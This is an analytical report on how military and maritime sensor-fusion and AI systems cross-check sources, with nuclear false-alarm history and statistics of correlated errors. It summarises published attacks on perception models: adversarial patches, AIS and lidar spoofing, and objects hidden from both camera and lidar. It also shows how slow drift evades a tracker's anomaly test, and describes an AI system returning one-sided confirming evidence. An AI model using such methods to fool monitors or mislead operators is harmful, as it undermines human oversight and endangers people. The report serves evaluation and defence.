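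The size check is meant to catch a false tanker identity placed over a buoy, and this deception should also produce the pattern pass, pass, fail. The AIS and radar contacts agree that something is there and on where it is, and only the size is wrong. With equal steps of 0.3, the summary formula would give this fake the highest possible score. The algorithm would lower its score from 0.75 to 0.7, which an operator would hardly notice. The order of the checks also matters in the algorithm, since a contact that fails first and then passes twice ends at 1.0.

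Developers can avoid this by giving the size check a much larger step, since the method allows a different step for each check. But the paper gives 0.3 only as an example and doesn't report which values the team used in its tests.

Another approach is to use standard probability theory. Suppose real ships pass a check nine times in ten and fakes pass it one time in ten. A pass should multiply the odds that the contact is real by nine. If the initial 0.75 is a genuine probability, the odds start at three to one, and two passes raise them to 243 to one. Suppose also that one real ship in a thousand fails the size check, as do nine fakes in ten. Failing that check divides the odds by 900, so the tanker on a buoy ends at a probability of about 0.21, whatever the order of the checks. This calculation assumes that the checks go wrong independently. It also needs measured pass rates for real and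 false contacts, which nobody has published for DFCR.

### What the Plymouth tests found

The team recorded its data over several days between 2022 and 2024 on a test range off Plymouth. It also demonstrated attacks and defences live at sea, but the published figures come from attacks the researchers added to the recordings. The figures therefore reflect real waves, clutter and traffic, but not the difficulty of carrying out an attack from another vessel.

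The first of four experiments used 300 clean scenes in which every contact was real. In the second, a search program altered the images in 100 scenes until the AIS and radar models reported contacts that didn't exist. The third attacked only the camera's model, using adversarial patches that made it report false objects. In the fourth, the researchers inserted one, three or five false AIS and radar signals into each scene, with 100 scenes for each number.

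The main measure is mean squared error. For each contact, the researchers took the difference between the score and the right answer, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. They then squared these differences and averaged them, so lower is better. For example, a false contact with a score of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.49. The paper also reports the average difference without squaring, which gives the average scores in the last two columns.

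| Test | Error, baseline | Error, DFCR | Reduction | Average score, baseline | Average score, DFCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data (contacts real) | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Image perturbation (contacts false) | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Camera patch (contacts false) | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| One spoofed signal | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.00 |
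| Three spoofed signals | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Five spoofed signals | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The paper's main result is a reduction in error of up to 100% for both patches and spoofing. Both figures are correct, but they come from the easiest case for a cross-check, in which one source shows a false contact and the others show nothing to match it. The patch result is still impressive compared with the usual defence, adversarial training, which only reduced the error from 0.254 to 0.199 using 197 attacked examples. The single-spoof test had no failures in 100 scenes, but even if those scenes were fully independent, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

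With three spoofed signals, most of the benefit disappears. The false contacts kept an average score of 0.69, while genuine contacts in the clean test averaged 0.75, so the scores would give an operator little reason to distrust the false contacts more than the genuine ones. Going from one spoofed signal to three raised the error from zero to 0.514. This doesn't fit Walter and colleagues' claim that additional spoofed signals give the system more information and so improve its performance, although the change from three to five does. The error probably rose because false AIS and radar signals sometimes landed close enough together to confirm each other, but Walter and colleagues don't test this.

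The perturbation attack also aimed to corrupt two sources at once, and DFCR removed about a third of the error. Compressing the images as JPEGs did better, with an error of 0.195. The researchers have good reason not to rely on compression alone, because its results varied more from scene to scene, it can erase small, distant boats, and it does nothing against a false AIS broadcast. They suggest combining it with DFCR, which seems sensible, but they did not test this.

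On clean data, the cross-checks raised the average score of real contacts but also spread the scores out, increasing the standard deviation from 0.169 to 0.242. If the best contact scored 1, the reported range implies that the worst real one scored about 0.23, below the 0.3 cut-off that the team initially used for detections. According to the paper's closing discussion, DFCR keeps detection reliable and does not degrade the original model. The checks run after the detection model, so they don't degrade it, but they could still have given some real vessels misleadingly low scores. The paper doesn't give a false alarm rate, which would show how often that happened.

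In the discussion, the researchers are more careful about other limits and describe protection against data poisoning as plausible but untested. The checks also raised the average processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds per run, and an attacker might overload the system by filling the screen with contacts. The researchers recommend that such AI first assist human operators, and DFCR is consistent with this because it displays low scores instead of deleting the contacts.

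The tests also do not show how well DFCR would handle convincing radar spoofing or an attack aimed at its final score. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) states that, in road vehicles, a cross-check works only if the attacker cannot falsify both the message and the sensor readings that would contradict it.

### Real objects that only one sensor detects

A contact with no AIS match may still be real. International rules require AIS on vessels over 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships, so many small boats legitimately have none. In a March 2026 press release, ThayerMahan (2026), a maritime surveillance company, described an 18-day trial in the Gulf of Maine sponsored by the US fisheries enforcement office. Its acoustic sensors detected vessels at long range, including some that were not transmitting AIS, though the release gives no error rates. A vessel with no AIS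 signal may be the most interesting contact to someone looking for smugglers or an enemy navy, so a rule that lowers its score for lack of confirmation can draw attention away from it.

Ships that report their positions honestly can also fail a cross-check. AIS positions come from the ship's satellite-navigation receiver, so a false navigation signal (spoofing) shifts the reported position but not the radar echo. Raymaker and colleagues analysed messages from over 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025 and found 31 areas with persistent anomalies, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing. In those waters, a cross-check could correctly flag false AIS positions for many real ships at once, but it would be a mistake for an operator to conclude that the ships didn't exist.

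AIS records alone cannot show whether an anomaly is spoofing or a data fault. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a prototype that searches these records for signs of spoofing, also flagged events around Amsterdam and Stockholm that may be data faults. Checking whether radar detects the ship at its reported position or elsewhere would help to distinguish spoofing from such faults.

DFCR uses a single score for both contacts that nothing confirms and contacts that another sensor contradicts. An operator should point a camera at an unconfirmed contact, but ask who might be lying about a contradicted one. Displaying separate labels for the two would take little extra work, since the software already has the results of each check.

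### A boat that looks harmless to every sensor

The opposite problem arises when an attacker physically disguises a real boat. The radar and camera both show a boat, so a basic cross-check finds no conflict. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied this threat to ports, where an uncrewed attack craft might look like a fishing boat or a pleasure boat. He first tested adversarial patches by adding them digitally to images of such craft. In 420 attempts, none made a detection model label a hostile boat as harmless. Between 5% and 29% of patches hid the boat from the camera under normal viewing conditions, depending on the model and how much the attacker knew about it. A basic cross-check would flag a hidden boat because its radar echo would have no camera match.

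Reifschneider adds a prediction about movement. If the camera labels a boat "recreational", the software looks up how fast real pleasure boats usually close on a berth or an anchored ship, and flags the boat if it closes faster. An attacker can easily repaint a boat, but that doesn't hide a fast approach. He set the limit at 10.9 knots, using only ordinary traffic and aiming for 5% false alarms.

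He tested the idea by replacing the last part of ordinary vessels' recorded tracks with a simulated attack. The closing-speed check flagged 94–95% of attackers disguised as pleasure boats when they came straight in at 15 to 20 knots, while a check on speed alone flagged about 12%. Together, the two checks raised false alarms on 4.9% of ordinary approaches, but on 12.3% of those by pleasure boats. At a port with 200 pleasure-boat approaches a day, that would mean about 25 false alarms from the kind of boat an attacker is most likely to imitate.

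Unlike the Plymouth team, Reifschneider also simulated opponents who know the check. Some took indirect routes that kept them under both limits. The checks flagged 27% of these attacks when they began within four nautical miles and about 3% when they began at twelve. The longer route took about 70 minutes, which gives a patrol boat or a lookout more chance to notice the attacker. Turning towards the target at the last moment usually triggered an alarm, but left half a minute or less to respond.

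Reifschneider's study is stronger evidence than the Plymouth results in one respect, because it gives both a detection rate and a false alarm rate and shows how an informed opponent changes them. But it involved no real attack craft and used AIS tracks in place of radar, which leaves out radar noise and all the small boats that carry no AIS, so in that respect it is weaker. Reifschneider says live trials are necessary before anyone deploys the method.

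### Military trials

Military teams have tested multi-sensor systems at sea, but to answer other questions. *MARITIME UAS DETECTION* (Leutermann, 2025), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes a system that warns special forces in small boats about drones. It combines radio, visible-light, infrared, radar and acoustic sensors from several manufacturers. In field tests, the team connected five types of sensor within 72 hours, and the system kept working in Sea State 4 (waves of roughly one to two and a half metres). It also cut clutter on the operator's display by more than 90%, but that figure does not distinguish between merging duplicate symbols for one drone and discarding real drones.

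The sea test took place in September 2025 at Bold Machina, a NATO special forces exercise in the Netherlands. According to the US Navy's account (Linehan, 2025, *Rapidly Developed Counter-Drone Prototype Succeeds at NATO's Bold Machina*), the system tracked drones in real time as four types flew at the boat, although the team had not fully integrated it beforehand. One type received its commands through an optical fibre. A radio sensor has no control signal to detect from such a drone, so a rule that required the radio sensor to agree would wrongly discount it. The other sensors also have weaknesses. One supplier's technology chief told the Navy that on a hot day drones stand out against the sky on a thermal camera but not against the ground, and that some motor speeds can fool microphones.

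After its third sighting of an unfamiliar drone, the system added the type to its library and labelled it a threat. This is useful against new equipment, but an opponent could stage the sightings, so the feature should be tested for data poisoning. Neither account reports a spoofing test, a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The trials therefore show that different sensors can feed one display at sea, but little about how well those sensors detect deception.

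Other trials concern the boat's own position, which every comparison between AIS and radar depends on. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) describes a system that finds a ship's position by matching the coastline and buoys on its radar with its electronic chart. The system compared this position with the satellite-navigation fix and detected a spoofing attack in data from sea trials in Denmark. MarineLink's *Voyant Demos GPS-Denied Navigation on Autonomous Vessel for UK MOD* reported a demonstration of similar software on an uncrewed vessel in the Solent, for Britain's defence ministry. The software found the vessel's position by comparing live radar with stored maps, without satellite navigation. The report gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention a test of whether the software could detect spoofing.

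## When several sources share the same error

When Walter and colleagues inserted three spoofed signals instead of one, many of the false contacts kept high scores, probably because false AIS and radar signals sometimes confirmed each other. Every cross-check has this weakness, because two sources can agree when both are wrong in the same way, and on the screen this looks the same as when both are right. A shared error affects several sources at once through a common cause, so agreement is good evidence only if the sources tend to fail separately.

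### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a camera model and a radar classifier each classify objects as missile launchers or not, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or one in 400.

Usually the errors are not quite independent. Statisticians describe how far they occur together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one source's errors have no bearing on the other's and 1 if the two always err together. To calculate it, give each source a 1 when it is wrong and a 0 when it is right. The covariance of these two numbers is the probability that both are wrong minus p², where p is the error rate. Dividing the covariance by the variance, p(1 − p), gives ρ. Rearranged, this becomes:

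P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.3, the probability that both sources are wrong together is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 1.7%. That is one case in 60, nearly seven times as often as if their errors were independent, although neither source is less accurate.

The effect on a commander's decision can be larger than one would expect from such small percentages. Suppose only one in 100 of the vehicles under review is a launcher, and both sources classify a vehicle as a launcher. The last column below gives the probability that they are right, assuming the same correlation for launchers and other vehicles.

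| Correlation of errors | Both sources wrong | Chance it is a launcher when both say so |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 26% |
| 1 | 5% | 16% |

The bottom row gives the same result as having one source. At a correlation of 0.3, the second source still helps, but the vehicle is more likely to be something else.

Adding sources doesn't solve the problem if they all depend on the same signal. If a false navigation signal misled every source in 1% of cases, and each source otherwise erred independently 4% of the time, each would be wrong in about 5% of cases. Three independent sources with that error rate would all be wrong about once in 8,000 cases, but three that share the signal would all be wrong about once in 100. Ten sources would do no better, because the false signal would still mislead all of them in 1% of cases.

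How much agreement between sources proves also depends on the kind of question. Two wrong sources necessarily agree on a yes-or-no question. If the question is where a truck is, two sources with unrelated faults will probably give different positions, and a cross-check will detect the difference. A shared cause tends to shift both positions by the same amount in the same direction. Agreement on a position is therefore strong evidence against random faults but very weak evidence against a false signal that both sources use.

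### Where shared errors come from

Satellite navigation is the most common shared dependency. For example, a drone's camera, laser rangefinder and radar all calculate a truck's position from the drone's own position, which comes from satellites. Many systems also set their clocks by the same satellites, so a false signal can make reports harder to match as well as corrupt the positions in them.

A series of human reviews can miss an error if they all rely on the same faulty data. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told the House intelligence committee that July that an analyst had used an unsound method to locate the agency from its street address. Officers then checked the target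 against several databases, none of which had the embassy at its current address. Tenet called the process circular. Part of the review compared the coordinates with an entry that came from the same analysis, so their agreement did not confirm the location.

Models can share errors because they learned from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. In one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

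This matters for any plan to have one language model check another's intelligence summary. Palantir names models from several suppliers as replacements for Claude in Maven, and users could easily mistake models from three companies for three independent sources. Kim and colleagues tested models on general knowledge and the screening of job applications, so the correlation between errors could be higher or lower in intelligence work.

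Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that images altered to fool one image model often fooled others, including models trained on different examples. A second model of different origin is still a better check than a copy of the first, but training two models on different data does not make them independent.

Many reports can also come from a single source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that virtually all the information behind this belief came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports from him. An analyst who searched the files would have found many consistent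 reports, which would have made the claim look stronger. A false report can also do damage without being repeated. In 2026, a single AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo led the US military to prepare a boarding before anyone found it to be false, according to a CNN account relayed in Truthout's *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*.

### Fifteen thousand indications

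Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command, has described how software could produce a Curveball file in seconds. The example appeared in a Persian article, Young Journalists Club's *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی*. The outlet is linked to the Iranian state and hostile to the US military, so its framing calls for some caution, but the example itself makes sense.

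In Moore's scenario, someone becomes suspicious of a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be linked to military activity. The person asks an AI system to find evidence for the idea instead of testing it. The system returns 15,000 indications that appear to confirm it, but the house may still be the wrong target.

Young Journalists Club dates this interview to the night of a Republican election defeat. It also cites an October 2026 interview in which Moore argued that AI's speed should give people more time to judge, and that they should be able to examine the chain of evidence and weigh independent sources before deciding.

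This can happen even if the system invents nothing. It can return 15,000 genuine records and leave out the rest because the user asked for supporting ones. The outlet adds, apparently as its own comment, that many of the records may repeat one original source or be inferences built on each other.

Even 15,000 records with separate origins might mean very little. Suppose the system can search ten million records about the district, and 0.15% of them, or 15,000, fit the theory by chance because they mention a dark vehicle, a phone near the house or a visitor whom somebody once flagged. The analyst needs to know how many records the same search would return for an ordinary house down the street. If it would also return 15,000 for that house, the records don't support the theory. If it would return 40, the result deserves attention, although the analyst would still have to establish where the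 records came from.

An analyst could make this comparison without redesigning the software by running the same request on 20 nearby houses chosen at random, and could then ask for evidence against the theory. But both steps take time, and the person in Moore's example already believes the answer.

### Three false alarms of nuclear attack

The best-documented cases of people checking one source against another under pressure come from nuclear early warning. The systems were simple by current standards, but the officers using them, like a commander looking at a fused display, had a few minutes to decide whether several alarming indications had separate causes or the same one.

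On 9 November 1979, screens at four American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. The centres included those of the Pentagon and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. NORAD's officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and judged the alarm false within about six minutes. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined the system's failures in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981). The four screens agreed because data from a simulated attack, used for a software test, had entered the live system and reached all of them.

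On 3 June 1980 the error arose downstream of the sensors, in NORAD's communications equipment, where a faulty chip put false missile counts into messages that should have contained zeros. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reconstructed the night in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). At about 2:26 in the morning, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. When asked for confirmation, NORAD had no sign of an attack from its satellites or radars. The numbers on the displays also followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different command centres did not all match. The chip caused another false alarm three days later.

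The satellites and radars had worked properly on both occasions. NORAD's officers caught the errors because they could bypass the shared part of the system and ask the sensor sites what they had detected. A commander with only the final display would have had no independent source, however many sensors fed into it. Similarly, users of an AI platform that merges 179 feeds on one screen can cross-check what it shows only if they can still reach the feeds without going through the merging software.

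The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began in the sensors. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, the Oko satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches and reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, and he refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack.

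Petrov's reasoning about numbers was also a kind of cross-check, between the alarm and what he believed about American plans. He had a second source as well. In his interview with the BBC's Russian service 30 years later, he recalled that radar operators had told him they had registered no missiles. This was weak evidence in the first minutes, because ground radar in the Soviet Union could not detect a missile over the American Midwest until it rose above the horizon. The lack of radar detections became convincing only once enough time had passed for real missiles to appear. Arab News credits Petrov with preventing a retaliatory strike, but it is uncertain whether a report of an attack from him would alone have led to one, since his superiors would also have had to decide whether to wait for the radars.

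American early warning relies on dual phenomenology, the principle that two types of sensor based on different physics should confirm an attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines shortly after launch, and ground radars later detect radio waves reflected from the missile or its warheads. Few natural sources of error affect both types of sensor. Sunlight reflected off clouds can look like engine heat to a satellite, but it produces no missile-like radar echo. Conversely, in October 1960 the new warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, which produces no rocket plume.

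The rule has two limits. First, it takes time, because the radar cannot confirm an attack until the missile comes into view. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, but one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner, so waiting for the second confirmation may leave almost no time to decide. Second, the incidents of 1979 and 1980 showed that using sensors based on different physics does not help if a shared computer or cable later corrupts both reports.

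Backup communication lines can share a point of failure that their owners don't know about. Scott Sagan describes such a case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of nuclear accidents. On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost contact with both NORAD and the Thule radar, as it would have if both had been attacked. The lines were supposed to be redundant, but they passed through a single telephone facility in Colorado, which had failed. A bomber flying near Thule confirmed by radio that the base was still there. It could do so because it used neither the telephone lines nor the radar.

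### Attacks on fused perception

Nobody in these three cases was trying to cause a false alarm. The best public evidence on deliberate attempts to fool several sensors comes from self-driving cars, which combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

A developer can combine camera and lidar data in two ways. One is to use separate models, which each produce a list of objects, and have a simpler program compare or merge the lists. The other is to feed both kinds of data into a single neural network, which produces one list. The single network is often more accurate in ordinary conditions, because it can combine a faint shape in the picture with a few laser points that would mean little alone. But this form of sensor fusion provides no cross-check, because there is no second list to compare with the first.

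*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on systems that fuse camera and lidar data. The attacks targeted only the camera, which engineers had often regarded as the less important sensor. All six fused models tested were vulnerable. One kind of attack lowered a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.824 to 0.353, and another lowered the confidence score of one chosen object from 0.728 to 0.156. The lidar data was untouched throughout, so a separate lidar model could have contradicted the result, but in the fused network the camera error overrode the lidar data. The 2026 work on camera-radar fusion found a similar imbalance, with attacks on the camera doing most of the damage.

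Keeping the models separate is not enough against an attacker who prepares for both. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested the fusion software in industry-grade open-source driving systems. They 3D-printed objects that looked ordinary to a person but that the combined system failed to detect. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across different objects and fusion methods, and in simulation a car running one of the systems hit the object every time. This is the result that most directly contradicts the argument for multiplying small probabilities, because a single physical object caused both errors and they were therefore not independent.

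In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that fusing lidar with a camera stopped earlier spoofing attacks that had worked against lidar-only systems. They then designed an attack whose false laser signals stayed consistent with the camera's picture. All eight perception systems they examined, including the fused ones, were significantly vulnerable to it. Defences that looked for conflicts between the sensors did not detect the attack because it created none. Two sensors can check each other only on quantities that both measure. A camera measures direction well but distance badly, so it could not contradict the false distance.

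Newer work has weakened the argument that such deception is impractical outside a laboratory. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, made objects disappear from the lidar data of a car driving at 60 kilometres an hour, with a success rate of at least 96%. They attacked one sensor, so a separate camera model might have caught the error. But it now looks less safe to assume, as engineers who defend cross-checks often do, that the harder sensor can be spoofed only in perfect conditions.

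Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) propose a defence in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*: software estimates how trustworthy each source is and updates the estimate as other sources confirm or contradict it. In simulation, this improved the combined picture under attack. The method sensibly treats disagreement as information about the source as well as the object. It would presumably do less well if most of the sources shared one error, because an accurate source would then appear untrustworthy.

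All these experiments concern cars, which use cheap sensors over short distances. Military radars use other frequencies and have some protection against deception, and an enemy may know less about them than a researcher knows about published software. But an enemy also has a larger budget than a researcher. The results show what kinds of failure are possible, but not how often a military system would be fooled.

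The rule for combining separate sensors also determines which attacks are easy. If two independent sensors each miss 5% of real targets, software that requires both to report a target will miss 9.75% of them, and an opponent can hide by fooling only one sensor. Software that accepts a report from either sensor will miss only 0.25%, but an opponent can then create a false target by fooling only one. Requiring both sensors therefore protects civilians from false targets but makes hiding easier, which may be acceptable before a strike but not in a system that warns of incoming missiles.

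### Decoys and false positions in Ukraine and the Gulf

Armies built objects to deceive several kinds of observer long before neural networks existed. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine was using wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, that looked real on Russian drone cameras. The drone crews passed the positions to warships in the Black Sea, and a Ukrainian official said the replicas had drawn at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukraine had an interest in publicizing this success, but an American diplomat also told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have destroyed more of the launchers than the United States had sent.

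A wooden decoy can fool a camera, but it doesn't look like a running engine to a thermal sensor or like a steel vehicle to radar. The Czech company Inflatech sells inflatable tanks and launchers that also imitate the heat and radar signatures of real ones. A cross-check between a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar would then show all three wrongly agreeing that the decoy is real. Such a decoy is the military counterpart of the printed object in Cao and colleagues' experiments, and its maker doesn't need to know anything about the target's neural network.

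The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that more than half of the drones Russia was then sending towards Ukraine were unarmed decoys. They were cheap, and on radar they could be indistinguishable from armed drones. Defenders use up ammunition on the decoys, and crews learn that most radar tracks of this kind are harmless, which is dangerous because some of the drones carry explosives.

Sources that observe different aspects of a target work better against decoys than additional sensors observing its surface. A real launcher arrives by road, leaves tracks, receives supplies and sometimes fires, while an opponent would have to stage all of this for an inflatable one. Reifschneider's check on closing speed similarly compares a boat's appearance with its behaviour. An opponent can imitate behaviour too, but has to keep it up for days with real vehicles.

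False positions have caused confusion around the same war. In June 2021, before the full-scale invasion, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported in USNI News that live webcams showed both ships in harbour at Odesa throughout. Many ship-tracking websites could have repeated the false track without adding any evidence, but the webcams could show it was false because they depended on neither AIS nor satellite navigation.

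Interference with satellite navigation in the Gulf has affected whole areas at a time. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward estimated that it was affecting nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Strait of Hormuz. On 17 June two tankers, *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, collided near the strait. The accident showed how little room for error there is in those waters, but it cannot simply be attributed to the interference, because the authorities in the United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

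On a ship's bridge, the electronic chart, the AIS transmitter and sometimes the clock all rely on the same satellite receiver, so comparing the chart with the AIS display won't reveal an error in the satellite position. A radar bearing on a headland is a good check because it doesn't depend on that receiver. Strange positions from hundreds of ships suggest a single cause, so software that monitors the area remotely should treat every AIS position nearby as less reliable, including those that look normal.

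The war in Ukraine also shows that a measured error rate can go out of date within weeks. Daniel Patt, a former DARPA official, told a congressional committee in 2023 that Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian electronic-warfare units had adapted, the figure was 6%. The correlation between two sources' errors is no more stable, since sources that failed separately for years can start failing together once an opponent finds what they have in common.

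### How to test for independence

Testers can directly measure whether sources tend to make accidental errors together. They collect cases with known answers, record every source's answers, and count how often two sources are both wrong. They then compare this with the product of the two error rates, which is the rate expected if the errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, two independent sources that are each wrong 5% of the time should both be wrong two or three times. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the expected number is about 17, so a test of this size would reveal the difference. More accurate sources require more test cases, because if each is wrong only 1% of the time, independence predicts one joint error in 10,000 cases.

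In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a hypothetical anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program processed the same million test cases. Most were very reliable, but in 1,255 cases two or more failed together, far more often than independence would predict. The programmers had worked separately and still made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Difficult conditions can cause shared errors in sensors and models too, because fog, clutter and unusual vehicles make all of them worse at the same time. The test cases therefore have to include bad conditions, and testers should report the joint error rate in those conditions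 separately from the average.

Counts of past errors don't cover causes that have not yet occurred. Testers can check for these by introducing a known fault at a suspected common point, on a closed range or in a copy of the system, and counting how many sources give a different result. If altering one database entry changes three supposedly independent assessments, the three count as one. Testers can do the same with the navigation signal, the clock, the network and the software that merges the sources. The General Accounting Office's account of the 1979 incident suggests keeping test data well away from the live system.

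To assess resistance to manipulation, testers need to mount an adaptive attack aimed at making the sources agree on something false. The useful results are the share of attempts in which all the sources were wrong together and the cost and time of each success. Passing the test shows only that the system withstood that team of attackers.

Each written intelligence report should record its original source, so that software can group reports that trace back to the same intercept, image or informant and show the analyst how many origins there are, for example "15,000 records, 3 origins". Some origins will be unknown, and it would be safer to assume that those records may share one source than to count each as a separate source.

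Testers would have to repeat all this after each major change, since a new language model, data supplier or shared software update can create a new dependency. The Pentagon probably lacks the staff for this. By February 2026 it had filled only three of the ten authorised posts in the responsible-AI section of its chief digital and AI office, according to a report by congressional auditors cited by Young Journalists Club.

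## Whether automatic anomaly checks catch errors and deliberate attacks

A cross-check needs a second source, but often there isn't one, or it has the same error as the first. Software can still compare each piece of data with what is normal and flag anything too different. The method depends on whether the software is checking a track, an image, or the model and training data behind them.

### Checking a track against its prediction

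A tracking program uses its latest estimate of a truck's position and speed to predict where the truck will be when the next measurement arrives. Measurement and prediction never match exactly, because sensors are noisy and drivers brake and turn. To judge whether a difference is suspicious, the program divides the difference on each axis by its typical size, squares the results and adds them:

d² = (Δeast/σ₁)² + (Δnorth/σ₂)²

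Each σ is a standard deviation that covers both the sensor's error and the uncertainty of the prediction. The formula assumes that errors on the two axes are unrelated. The general version is d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the list of differences and S is a table of their variances and how they vary together.

Suppose both standard deviations are 100 metres, and a measurement lies 300 metres east and 400 metres north of the prediction. The score is 3² + 4² = 25. If nothing is wrong and the differences follow a bell curve, the scores follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each axis. The chance of a score above t is then e^(−t/2), which equals 1% when t is 9.21. A program that flags everything above 9.21 will flag one good measurement in 100. A score of 25 or more would occur by chance about once in 270,000 measurements.

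At a false alarm rate of one in 100, a radar that updates a track every second would produce about 36 false alarms an hour on that track alone. Engineers therefore often set a higher threshold or wait until several measurements in a row fail. A high score also isn't enough to identify the cause, since a false navigation signal and a truck swerving off the road can both produce one. Many trackers ignore any measurement that scores above the threshold. This protects a track from a single bad reading, but if the track itself is wrong, the tracker will ignore the correct measurements.

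Slow drift is much harder to detect, because the program updates its estimate after every measurement and so follows the error. For example, a simple tracker for a parked truck might move its estimate halfway towards each new measurement. If a false signal shifts the measured position by another 10 metres with each update, the gap between measurement and prediction settles at 20 metres, which gives a score of only 0.04 before random noise. After 100 updates, the truck appears about a kilometre from its true position, and the drift has not triggered the test. The drift would have to exceed about 150 metres per update to cross the threshold on its own.

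Engineers can look for drift by averaging the differences over time, since random errors tend to cancel out and a steady drift does not. Over 400 updates, the average of random 100-metre differences would usually lie within about 10 metres of zero, so a steady 20 metres would stand out, but by then the false position would be four kilometres off. If the tracker also estimated speed, this test would miss the drift, because the tracker would treat it as slow movement and predict it correctly. Only outside information, such as a recent photograph of the parked truck, would then reveal the error.

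### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

Software compares each new image with the images used to train the recognition model, because nobody can predict exactly what the next image will look like. It compares features, the perhaps several hundred numbers that the later layers of a neural network compute from each image. Similar objects usually have similar features, so this works better than comparing pixels, nearly all of which can differ between two photographs of the same truck taken an hour apart.

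In one common method, engineers calculate the average list for each class in the training data and how much the numbers vary around it. For a new image, the software measures the distance to the nearest class average, called the Mahalanobis distance. The square of this distance is calculated in the same way as the track score, but with several hundred axes instead of two. A truck in the desert should be close to the average for "truck". A snow-covered tractor may be far from every class average, which would give the analyst a reason not to rely on the label.

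Features rarely follow a bell curve, so engineers usually set the threshold from examples. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) use a procedure that guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate. They score n good images that were not used to build the detector and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 950th score, and a new good image has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it.

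The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same conditions as the 999. In the paper's tests, severe but harmless image changes could make the detector flag too many good images. Setting a new threshold with images from the changed conditions brought the false alarm rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. A unit that moved from desert to snow would need a new set of images and someone to confirm they were good.

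A model may correctly label an unfamiliar type of truck and mislabel an ordinary one. An image's distance from the training data is therefore good evidence about whether conditions differ from those in training, but weaker evidence about whether any single label is correct.

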